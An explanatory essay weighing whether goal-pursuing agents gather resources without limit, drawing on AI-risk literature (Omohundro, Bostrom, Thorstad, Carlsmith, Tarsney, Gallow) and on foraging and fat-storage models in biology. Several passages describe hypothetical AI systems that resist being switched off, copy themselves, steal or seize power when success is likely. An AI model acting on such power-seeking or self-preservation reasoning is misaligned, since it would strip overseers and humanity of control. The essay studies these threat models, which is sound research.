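# Animals, people and firms as evidence on whether goal pursuers accumulate resources without limit

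## Why animals, people and firms bear on the question of power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcome, such as a crow, an accountant, a shipping company or a computer program that makes and carries out plans. The claim matters in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because, if nearly any aim gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, a machine with a harmless-sounding aim could still do enormous damage.

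The argument about power-seeking mostly concerns machines that could overpower everyone else, and nobody has observed such a machine. We have long been able to observe animals, people and firms pursuing goals, and most of them take much less than they could. Some writers therefore doubt the claim that goal pursuers accumulate resources without limit. How strongly this evidence counts against the claim depends on which part of it is in dispute and which animals, people or firms one considers.

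### Final goals, instrumental goals and a chess robot

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives the example of plane tickets. Passengers buy them because they want to get somewhere, so a full plane doesn't show that everyone on board enjoys buying tickets.

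The two instrumental goals that matter most here are resource accumulation and resisting interruption. Resource accumulation means building up a stock of things that will be useful later, as a household does when it saves money. Resisting interruption means acting so that nobody can stop, replace or remove the agent before it reaches its goal. A mild example is a student who turns off her phone to finish an essay, and a stronger one is a manager who gets a rival for his job transferred to another city.

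The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, predicted that a powerful enough robot that wants only to play chess would fight any attempt to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly by its own standard. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later condensed this argument into a single conditional. Matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal, including chess, and nothing in the robot's goal makes it care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2013), in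 *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that the robot would also want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea instrumental convergence. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, an observer who knows that a machine is intelligent can infer almost nothing about its final goal, but quite a lot about the goals it will adopt as means. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody says that people have a drive to do it.

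### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains an inference that is easy to read past. It begins with the observation that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success, for a wide range of goals, and concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls the two halves apart and adds a further claim that the argument about AI catastrophe needs:

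- Goal Realization: power and resources would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes for a pay cheque every month. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks most people would find total and permanent control of humanity unappealing even if they had a good chance of getting it.

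The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* with a different example. Being a billionaire might well help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. He also notes that "the AI will be incentivised to get power" can mean either that power would be good to have or that pursuing it would be rational, and that people tend to establish the first meaning, which is easier, and then rely on the second. Arbital, which is much more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, accepts that something can be a means to a goal without being the means an agent would choose. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but that is no reason to expect you to buy it when another seller charges $400.

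Living agents tell us hardly anything about Goal Realization, because it is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats a position as a set of prospects that the agent could choose between, each prospect being a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Write L(A) for the prospects open in position A, and u(A) for the expected value of the best of them by the agent's own standard. If A offers everything that B offers and perhaps more, then

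L(B) ⊆ L(A) implies u(A) ≥ u(B),

since adding items to a list cannot lower its maximum. A squirrel that ignores an acorn does nothing to disturb this. There is some room for observation at the edges, because real options almost always close off other options, and because a longer menu can itself be a burden. Gallow mentions the effort of choosing and the resentment of people with shorter menus. But when somebody turns down a promotion, the natural conclusion is that the promotion cost too much, and few would infer that the extra salary was useless.

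Goal Pursuit is different because it concerns what agents do, and theory has not settled it. Gallow modelled a machine whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices rationality alone would favour. The machine tended towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open later. He found no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources. Tarsney, with a similar model, did find several senses in which a randomly drawn agent is attracted to power. He also proved that, without some knowledge of the agent's desires, no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict which of two positions the agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent wants the power to block the few bad ones, while one that finds nearly every outcome worthless wants the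 power to bring about the few good ones, so the two may well make different choices from the start.

Because the theory is unsettled, it is useful to look at how animals, people and firms actually behave. The evidence is mixed. Bostrom observed that people usually acquire far more than their biological needs require, largely for comfort and social standing. Some pursuit of resources is therefore common, and the useful evidence is about how far it goes and what stops it.

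That is also why living agents bear on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though there is less evidence here. Hardly anyone has had a real chance to control everybody else, so we can't simply count how many people took it. But we can check whether agents keep seeking more power as more becomes available to them.

### Two meanings of "bounded"

People sometimes say that animals and humans don't accumulate resources without limit because they are "bounded", which can mean two things. It can mean that an agent has limited knowledge, time and ability. A club chess player who sees only three moves ahead is bounded in this sense, even if he wants to win every game he will ever play. It can also mean that an agent's wants are limited, as when someone who can afford fifty cups of coffee wants only one. From here on, "bounded" refers only to limits on an agent's knowledge, time and ability, and implies nothing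 about how much the agent wants.

Limited ability and limited wants can look identical from the outside, since in both cases the agent gets less than it could. But they support very different predictions about what happens when the agent becomes more capable. A chess player will win more games if his calculation improves, while a coffee drinker who wants one coffee will probably still buy one.

Limited wants are probably a weaker guarantee against unlimited accumulation than they appear. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, and each check would raise its confidence by a smaller amount that never quite reaches zero. If gathering resources requires no sacrifice and the machine has nothing better to do, it goes on gathering forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version with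 a single paperclip in a 2024 post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows how completely Bostrom assumes that taking over the world requires no sacrifice. If the agent also wanted to spend the coming week with its family, it would much rather do that than spend a month conquering the world to be slightly surer of its paperclip.

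### What makes an observed agent good evidence

Carlsmith developed the framework further in a 2025 essay, with the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live under a false name abroad. Let S be the value to her of carrying on as normal, V the value of the money in those circumstances, I how much she minds the lying and stealing on the way, F the value of trying and failing, and p her chance of success. Treating the choice as an expected-value calculation, she steals if

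p(V − I) + (1 − p)F > S.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that S is 0, V is 10, I is 4 and F is −8. At a 50% chance of success, the left-hand side is −1, and she doesn't steal. At a 90% chance, it is 4.6, and she does. Her wants are the same in both cases. An observer who saw only the years when she didn't steal would learn that theft looked like a bad deal at the time, but could not tell whether that was because of her scruples or the company's security.

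Restraint can therefore mean different things in different cases. Capability matters first, since an agent cannot decline an option it has never noticed. An animal that leaves food lying may have no way to store it. Carlsmith requires that an agent be able to search over plans, include the power-seeking plan in the search, and then stick to the plan it chose. He notes that people fail at the last step when they resolve to go to the gym every day and don't. The agent also needs a long enough horizon. An agent with ten minutes left to finish a piece of code may not have time to acquire more computers and use them, even if they would be very helpful.

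Strong cases probably differ from weak ones mainly in how much an agent must risk or give up to gain more. Tarsney argues that convergence predicts little in a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and where seeking it is risky and rules out a quiet private life. It predicts much more for an agent with a good shot at near-absolute power. Bostrom also allows that agents without easy means of expansion, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to gather more. An ordinary citizen who does not attempt a coup is therefore very weak evidence against convergence, and agents who could have gained much more with little effort but didn't are better tests. An agent that keeps gathering resources at great sacrifice is likewise stronger evidence for convergence than one that takes only what is easy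 to get. Gallow adds that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the drawbacks of further gain always depend on what the particular agent wants. One cannot assume that they shrink automatically as intelligence rises.

The chess robot also differs from almost every living creature in having only one goal. Firms come closest, since many exist chiefly to make money, though people with mixed motives run them. Omohundro compares his robot to a human sociopath and credits laws and enforcement with usually keeping such people from doing harm. He says, without citing a source, that sociopaths make up 4% of the population and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. If these figures are even roughly right, they suggest that law is not all that restrains people, because everyone else lives under the same laws and offends far less. The figures call for caution, though, because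 psychiatrists diagnose the condition partly from a history of offending.

The last and hardest consideration is what produced the agent's motives. Natural selection often makes creatures want for its own sake something that a pure planner would pursue only as a means. Arbital cites curiosity, which people feel even about facts they will never use. Bostrom notes that people also seem to value survival for its own sake, so a person who flees a fire is poor evidence about whether agents will protect themselves merely as a means to other goals. Natural selection can also produce restraint. In one of Bostrom's footnotes, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The larva gives up a resource it no longer needs without having reasoned about whether to keep it.

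Animals, people and firms are a narrow sample of possible agents. Bostrom thinks that human minds form a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Animals add some variety, but they come from the same evolutionary process, and firms consist of people. A million people who show restraint are therefore much weaker evidence than a million independent tests of whether goal pursuers accumulate resources without limit.

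But the range of possible minds doesn't show which minds will exist, either. Thorstad points out that there are many more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her, given how he came by his values. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect that a given car won't start. Carmakers select hard for cars that start. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether AI developers can select as effectively for restraint.

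## The argument from human restraint and three replies to it

People are capable agents with goals, and more power would help them reach most of those goals. Yet hardly anyone seeks unlimited power. According to the argument from human restraint, this shows that capability and goals are not enough to make an agent seek it. Anyone who expects a machine to do so therefore has to explain how the machine would differ from people.

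The conclusion is modest, because people could be an exception among capable agents. But they are the most capable agents with a long record of behaviour, so anyone defending a thesis about nearly all capable agents needs to explain why people hold back. There are three main explanations. Gaining more power may require too much of people, or they may expect to fail if they try (limited capability). They may care about other things that seeking power would damage (competing values). Or the more they have of something, the less they may want more of it (satiation).

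### Why people don't go for more

Gallow focuses mainly on what an agent must give up to gain power. He would rather keep his time than spend it trying to become a billionaire. If power just means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, he says, then anybody could use it. But anybody could also use free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping first to improve itself or hoard resources would delay the milk, so having only one goal makes this machine less inclined to gather power.

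Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because of the other things he cares about. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain. He also points out that toddlers and toads would be better able to get what they want if they controlled more resources, but that it doesn't follow that they are disposed to disempower humanity. The toad illustrates this logical gap well, but it is poor evidence of restraint because a toad can't form a plan to disempower humanity.

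The writer Jason Crawford (2023) starts from how people misbehave when they are supposed to be working for someone else. Politicians take bribes, doctors prescribe unnecessary procedures, lawyers pad their bills and scientists fake data, but they don't take over the world. He thinks a harmless goal would become dangerous only under extreme optimisation pressure, meaning a push to keep improving the result however small the gain and however many resources it takes. Arbital's example is a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. However good its plan is, there is always a slightly more reliable one that uses up one more star. Crawford objects that this would be a terrible return on investment, and that companies have commercial reasons to build systems that understand returns on investment. Even a real paperclip factory would be run for profit, so it would have reason not to flood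 the market with paperclips.

This objection assumes that the agent has some other use for the star. An agent that cares only about the button, as Bostrom's machine cares only about paperclips, gives up nothing by using up the star.

Crawford also discusses an experiment by the AI company OpenAI in which simulated players competed in tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek, in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. Carlsmith had taken this as an early sign that machines discover that resources are useful. Crawford noticed that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them to climb over walls. The hiders gathered resources only once their rivals made it necessary. He accepts that a player who could think many moves ahead might have locked the ramps away from the start.

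Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that people are maximisers. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) Always choosing the action with the best expected result takes far too much computation for any physical system. She therefore calls people "pseudo-agents", meaning that they push towards their goals without taking every good opportunity to reach them. She describes a scale that starts with a thermostat, continues with one that also controls the windows, and has near its far end a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. She suspects that people are not very far along this scale, though they already resemble maximisers enough to alarm her.

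Most human goals are also too short-term to reward huge accumulation. Grace observes that people plan years ahead, but rarely a hundred years ahead. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them, for example, shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing.

If people hold back partly because they are inconsistent, a more consistent agent might hold back less. Grace replies that an agent can try to become more consistent and fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences run in a circle, and they still do if the agent tries to fix them by deciding to like oranges and pears equally. She guesses that failed corrections like this one are rarer than corrections that help, so the worry mostly remains.

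### A rule for when to try

A version of the sum that Carlsmith's employee faced makes it easier to compare the three replies. Let p be the chance that a bid for power succeeds, S the value of success to the agent, F the value of failure, and B the value of its best alternative. Let C be the cost of the bid to the agent's other aims, which it pays whether or not the bid succeeds. (In the employee's case, S stood for carrying on as normal. Here B does that job.) The agent tries for power if

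pS + (1 − p)F − C > B.

As long as success is worth more than failure, this is the same as

p > (B + C − F) / (S − F),

so the right-hand side is the chance of success that the agent must beat before trying.

Suppose B is 100 and F is 0, and compare two agents. One is easily satisfied and values success at 110, only slightly more than what it already has. The other is hungry and values success at 1,000.

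| Situation | Easily satisfied agent (S = 110) | Hungry agent (S = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Small cost to other aims (C = 5) | Tries if p is above about 0.95 | Tries if p is above about 0.105 |
| Large cost to other aims (C = 50) | Never tries | Tries if p is above 0.15 |
| Certain success at no cost (p = 1, C = 0) | Tries | Tries |

In the middle row, the easily satisfied agent would need a probability above 150/110, or about 1.36, which is impossible. In the bottom row, both agents take the power, although one of them barely wants it.

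Punishment lowers F, the value the agent places on failure. If failure means prison, which both agents value at −500, and C is 5, the easily satisfied agent needs a chance of success of about 0.99 and the hungry one about 0.40. But punishment for failed attempts does not affect an agent that is certain to succeed, because (1 − p)F is then zero.

### Limited capability

According to this reply, people would take much more power if they could get it easily. Carlsmith grants that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because they are so unlikely to succeed. But most of them would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, because they do want the money and could get it with little effort.

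Carlsmith separates "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed if attempted, from the harder kind. You could perhaps rob your local drug store and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether you have any reason to try. An agent that can gain power easily can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that its scruples allow, so C falls along with the risk. He thinks the classic argument for AI catastrophe gets much of its force from assuming an agent that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

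Tarsney supports part of this reply with a formal argument. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value can't be in a better position than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is almost as valuable. He allows for exceptions when the agent's prospects are already very good without more power, or when it would lose a lot by seeking it. These correspond to a high B and a high C in the inequality, so his result is compatible with satiation and competing values.

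Power has always been hard for an individual to get because, as Grace points out, people owe most of their power to the society around them. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an American of average intelligence can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Somebody who tries to overpower everyone else is up against all that combined ability. Grace also thinks that particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, and that fewer kinds of motive would be safe in a more capable creature. Her examples support the reply, but they also suggest that an agent only somewhat cleverer than a person would still find power hard to get.

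Some people expect a superintelligence to sacrifice much less than we do to acquire resources and technology. But Gallow points out that how great a sacrifice is depends on the agent's desires. This is a problem for those people if they also accept the orthogonality thesis, since they then can't infer from the machine's intelligence what it would mind giving up.

I find this convincing about some costs but not others. Greater ability usually does raise p, since a better hacker can break into more systems whatever her goals. It also reduces the hours a project takes. But it doesn't make an agent mind lying less, and it may give the agent better things to do with each hour. If greater ability raises the value of the easily satisfied agent's ordinary life from 100 to 105, and C is still 5, the agent won't try even if it is certain to succeed.

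Lawful trade can also raise B. An agent that wants many paperclips could take over the world to make them, or it could sell its work and buy them. Seizing power is risky because other agents fight back, and a plot that needs many allies is more likely to leak. War also wastes resources that both sides could have kept by making a deal. Almost everybody wants something different from almost everybody else, yet few try to seize everything by force, probably in part because they benefit from trade. With C at 5, if the hungry agent can get 600 by trading, the chance of success it needs rises from 0.105 to 0.605.

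Even so, this agent would seize power rather than trade once it was certain to succeed, because seizing power would then be worth 995 to it after costs and trading only 600. An agent that trades may also still want a great deal, just as a person who uses only honest methods may still earn a billion dollars.

How much one agent's gain threatens the others depends on what they all want. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. But agents that want different things and won't defer to each other get in each other's way. Even goals that look compatible can conflict. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there weren't enough energy for both projects, they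 would compete for it.

### Competing values

On this reply, people hold back because gaining more power would mean sacrificing things they care about, such as honesty, other people's welfare or a quiet life with their families. If so, their restraint is real and they would turn down some very tempting offers, but we can't expect the same of every capable agent, since an AI system might not care about any of those things.

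Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we can't assume such a lack. Existing AI systems reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks it would be strange if a far more intelligent system failed to understand that permanently disempowering humanity is wrong. The system might understand this without being motivated by it, but anyone who claims so has to argue for it. Pointing out that a machine's morals may be imperfect isn't enough, he says, since his own are imperfect too. He also complains that many arguments rely on an agent that is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so.

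His 2026 paper describes two ways in which an agent's values could be bad enough to matter. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent minds the disempowerment of humanity much less than it should, so C is too small. In "rapid swamping", it wants something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm, so S is too large. Swamping is the harder problem for anyone relying on scruples. If the hungry agent with C at 50 had scruples and an appetite ten times as strong, so that C was 500 and S was 10,000, it would need a chance of success of only 0.06, down from 0.15. Most flaws in an agent's values would be much milder than this. Thorstad's example is a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea.

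It is hard to say how much of ordinary human honesty comes from values. Carlsmith notes that societies reduce crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He also doubts that any of us could be trusted with unlimited options and power. If he is right, human scruples work only within a limited range, and good behaviour at ordinary levels of power is weak evidence of how people would behave with far more.

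An agent could also dislike power itself, as a person might hate being in charge even when it would help. Tarsney finds this only slightly reassuring when we know nothing else about the agent, because an inbuilt liking for power then seems just as probable. We would need to know something about how the agent got its values before expecting it to dislike power in this way.

### Satiation

People stop eating when they are full, even if the food is free and nobody else wants it. According to the satiation reply, we evolved stopping points like this through natural selection, and an agent with a different origin might have none. But a maximiser could have stopping points too. Grace mentions in a note that a perfect maximiser could have a goal that is easy to satisfy completely.

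How much protection this gives depends on how the wish for more declines. Suppose the value of a fortune to its owner is 100 times its base-10 logarithm, a common way to model diminishing returns. Going from $1 million to $2 million then adds about 30 units of value, while going from $100 million to $101 million adds about 0.4. If trying for the extra million takes effort equivalent to 5 units, the poorer person will try when the chance of success is above about 17%, and the richer person won't try even if success is certain. But going from $100 million to $200 million also adds about 30 units, so if opportunities grow in proportion to wealth, someone who values money this way never stops. Someone for whom the value levels off completely at $100 million does stop there, whatever the size of the next opportunity.

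A satisfied agent may also want power in order to protect what it has. Tarsney compares "easy to please" and "hard to please" agents in two positions of power over ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so its expected value is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and about 0.92 if it boosts a good one. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0, so its expected value is about 0.11 if it rules out a bad outcome and 0.25 if it boosts the good one. Both agents can use power, but the easy-to-please one wants it mainly to avoid the bad outcome.

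The easily satisfied agent from the earlier table is therefore not always safe. It needed a 95% chance of success when its ordinary life was worth 100 and C was 5. If a threat lowers that value to 50, a chance just above 50% is enough. An agent like this may leave everyone alone for years and then fight hard when someone tries to switch it off.

### Telling the replies apart

A single refusal fits all three replies, but they make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

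| If this is what limits the agent | Gain becomes cheap and safe | Gain stops harming its other aims | Its holdings rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | It takes much more | Little changes | It takes more, if wealth makes further gain easier |
| Competing values | It still holds back while its other aims would suffer | It takes much more | Little changes |
| Satiation | It takes more only until it has enough | It takes more only until it has enough | It wants less |

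Windfalls are a good test of whether limited capability explains people's restraint, because they remove most of the effort and risk of gaining more. If people who come into easy money or unchecked authority quickly go after more, and keep doing so whenever it takes little effort or risk, then effort and risk probably held them back before. If competing values restrain them, they should still turn down gains that require betraying someone but accept similar gains that hurt nobody. Testing this requires comparing offers that differ in who suffers but carry the same chance of getting caught, since people may also refuse out of fear.

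The best way to test for satiation is to follow the same agent as its holdings grow. Comparing rich and poor people can mislead, because the rich may have become rich by wanting more than others do. What the agent would give up to get more also matters. A rich person who turns down extra work may want no more money, or may just have more enjoyable ways to spend the time (a higher B). If she would still accept the same sum as a gift and use it, she is probably not satiated.

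Several limits can hold an agent back at once, and removing only one of them may then change nothing. For example, the easily satisfied agent might have a 50% chance of success, with C at 50. If success becomes certain, seeking power gives it 60, which is less than the 100 it gets by doing nothing. If the cost to its other aims is removed instead, seeking power gives it 55. An experimenter who made only one of these changes would see no effect and might conclude that the limit in question didn't matter. With both changes, seeking power gives the agent 110, so it seeks power.

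## Models of when gathering more stops paying

An animal that walks away from food, like a rich person who turns down extra work, may have something better to do or may have had enough. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, have models of both cases. In some, an animal stops gathering in one place because it can gather faster in another, while in others it stops because a larger stock would harm it.

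### The marginal value theorem

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes or flower heads. A bird at a fresh bush picks the easiest berries first, so each minute brings in less than the one before. Flying to another bush takes time, during which the bird eats nothing, so it has to decide how long to stay.

The biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) addresses when a forager should leave a patch of food. *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1988) quotes his rule that foragers should leave when their rate of intake falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat". This average counts travel time as well as feeding time.

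The proof takes only a few lines, and Stone (2022), in *Proving the marginal value theorem*, gives every step. Let g(t) be the food a forager has gained after t minutes in a patch, and let T be the travel time between patches, all of them alike. One round of travelling and feeding takes t + T minutes, so the long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

The slope of this rate is

R′(t) = [g′(t) − R(t)] / (t + T),

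where g′(t) is the rate at which food is coming in at that moment. At the best length of stay, the slope is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

Another minute at the bush raises the bird's average only while the bush is yielding more than that average, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is higher than the current one. Stone's proof requires that travel takes some time and that the gain keeps rising during the stay, but more and more slowly.

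Suppose a bird gains g(t) = 12√t berries in t minutes at a bush and takes T minutes to travel between bushes. Its average rate is highest if it leaves when its current rate, 6/√t, equals its average over the whole round, 12√t/(t + T). This gives t = T, so with this curve the best stay is always as long as the journey. If bushes are four minutes apart, the bird should stay four minutes and take 24 berries, an average of 3 a minute over the eight-minute round. The bush is also yielding 3 a minute when the bird leaves. A one-minute stay would average only 2.4 a minute, and a nine-minute stay about 2.8. If the bushes are nine minutes apart, the bird should stay nine minutes and take 36 berries, and its average falls to 2 a minute.

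It is worth picking a bush more thoroughly when the next one is farther away. *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues, 2022) used a computer game in which human volunteers picked apples from trees that yielded less at each harvest. The best policy was to leave a tree when a harvest fell to about 6.7 apples if the next tree was six seconds away, and to about 5.7 if it was twelve seconds away.

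Real habitats contain good and bad patches. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) gives the general version of the rule, which is that a forager should leave each patch when its current yield falls to the long-run rate for the whole habitat, and should skip some poor patches. *MVT Explorer*, an interactive teaching tool, describes this long-run rate as the opportunity cost of the forager's time. A forager that stays another minute gives up the food it could have gained elsewhere, so the long-run rate plays the same role as B, the value of the best alternative, in the rule for when to try for power.

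### Why leaving a patch is no sign of satiation

When bushes are four minutes apart, the bird visits seven and a half bushes an hour and eats 180 berries. It leaves each bush while there is still food on it, but it never stops gathering. Somebody who watched only one bush might reasonably conclude that the bird was full, although over the whole day it eats as fast as the habitat allows.

The theorem assumes an insatiable forager. In the model, the bird values its thousandth berry as much as its first, and it leaves a bush only because it could use the time to gather more berries elsewhere.

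The length of the stay doesn't show how much the bird wants or gets, either. If every bush becomes twice as rich, so that g(t) = 24√t, the best stay is still four minutes, although the bird now averages 6 berries a minute. The doubling cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the equation. Calcagno and colleagues prove that this holds for any gain curve when all patches are alike, contrary to a common claim that foragers should stay longer in better habitats. They also show that improving one kind of patch should shorten stays in all the other kinds. A bird might therefore leave more berries on the old bushes because somebody planted better ones nearby. This could easily look like restraint, though the bird would be eating more than before.

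Calcagno and colleagues mention that biologists have also applied the theorem to viruses that multiply inside bacteria and then burst them open. A virus that waits longer gets more copies of itself from the cell but starts later on the next one. There is therefore a best time to burst the cell, even though a virus has no appetite to satisfy.

The theorem describes the best a forager could do, and real foragers may fall short of it. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists among the theorem's assumptions that the forager already knows how good the habitat is, recognises each type of patch on arrival and does not use anything it learns while foraging. Experiments are needed to establish how closely animals and people follow the rule.

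Returns can also diminish while the patch stays full. Schlender, Rieger and Eggert (2025), in *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions*, apply the theorem to a supermarket, where staff restock the shelves and one customer can hardly empty them. Returns diminish there as the shopper's needs are met. Somebody with pasta and sauce already in the trolley gains less from another packet of pasta, however much is left on the shelf. The paper represents this with two functions. One gives the goods a person obtains for a given effort, and the other gives how much those goods contribute to the person's survival. In Charnov's model, the first function flattens out as the patch empties. A limit on the total amount worth having depends on the second function, and the clearest examples come from body fat.

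### Reserves that can be too large

Small birds in winter carry less fat than they could. *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* (Lima, 1986) explains this as a trade-off between the risk of starving and the risk of being caught by a predator. A fat bird can survive longer when snow or ice covers its food. But it also needs more food to maintain itself, so it spends more time feeding where predators can attack, and it is probably slower to escape.

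Lima simulated winters on a computer to find the body mass that gave a bird its best chance of survival. The best mass was higher where food shortages were more frequent or severe, where the weather was colder and where food was more abundant. It was lower where there were more predators. This fits the observation that birds of the same species tend to be heavier further north and in midwinter.

Some invented numbers show how the compromise works. Suppose a bird with no fat has a 64% chance of starving over the winter, and each day's worth of fat halves that chance. Suppose also that a hawk has a 4% chance of catching a bird with no fat, and each day's worth of fat adds 1.5 percentage points.

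| Fat reserves (days of food) | Chance of starving | Chance that a hawk catches it | Total chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 23% |
| 4 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 2% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 13% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 16% | 16.25% |

The bird does best with five days of fat. A sixth day would lower its starvation risk by 1 point but raise its predation risk by 1.5 points. Unlike the berry picker, this bird has a reason to stop even if it has nowhere better to go.

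The bird stops adding fat only because fat makes it easier for a hawk to catch. Without that drawback, each extra day of reserves would make the bird slightly safer. Beyond nine days of reserves, each extra day's worth would save fewer than one bird in a thousand, but the benefit would never quite reach zero. Bostrom's paperclip-counting machine likewise had no drawback to gathering more and always gained slightly from it.

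Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, compare fat to the sea walls that failed to keep out Japan's 2011 tsunami. The wall at Kamaishi was 1.2 km long and 5 metres high and cost $1.5 billion, and Japan has 22,000 km of similar coastline. Each extra metre of height would cost more than the last and protect against a rarer wave. They point out that this reasoning explains why evolution wouldn't push animals to become much fatter, but not why animals actively resist getting fatter. For that, extra fat must do some harm, and they think the main harm is a greater risk of predation.

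Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, worked out the best behaviour for an imaginary animal that burns energy at every time step and dies if its energy reserves reach zero. At each step, it can rest in a safe refuge or forage, with a 40% chance of finding food and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a predator attacks. A predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. With these numbers, the animal does best to forage when its reserves are at or below 19 units and rest when they are higher.

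In these models, carrying too little fat is much more dangerous than carrying too much. The invented bird's chance of dying rises by 9.5 percentage points if it carries three days' less fat than the best amount, but by only 2.75 points if it carries three days' more. This is because the chance that a run of bad luck will outlast the bird's reserves falls steeply as those reserves grow, whereas the danger from predators rises slowly. Higginson and colleagues found the same imbalance when they added famines to the model. They conclude that natural selection against overshooting the best weight is usually weak, and that very tasty food could easily overcome any controls it has produced.

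Starvation was also a rare cause of death in their model, even though the risk of it was the only reason to carry more fat than was needed to stay alive. Hunger can therefore strongly influence behaviour even when few animals die from it. Something similar may be true of people who save for emergencies they rarely face.

The evidence that predation is the main disadvantage of carrying fat is good but not conclusive. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins compared the body mass of British great tits since 1950 with the changing numbers of sparrowhawks, their main predator, and found that fat reserves were linked to the risk of predation. But Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski (2001) describe the evidence that extra weight hampers escape as equivocal. The disadvantage could come partly from the extra time that heavier birds spend looking for food.

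Fat has other disadvantages, too. The University of Bristol's *Why bats, rats and cats store different amounts of fat* reports earlier work by Higginson, McNamara and Houston on differences between species. Carrying weight takes more energy for bats, which fly, than for cats, which rest much of the time. A 2023 review, *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, argues that the logic holds even without predators. Heavier people use more energy, move less easily, injure themselves more and face stigma, so people also have a best level of fat, which should be higher when their food supply is uncertain.

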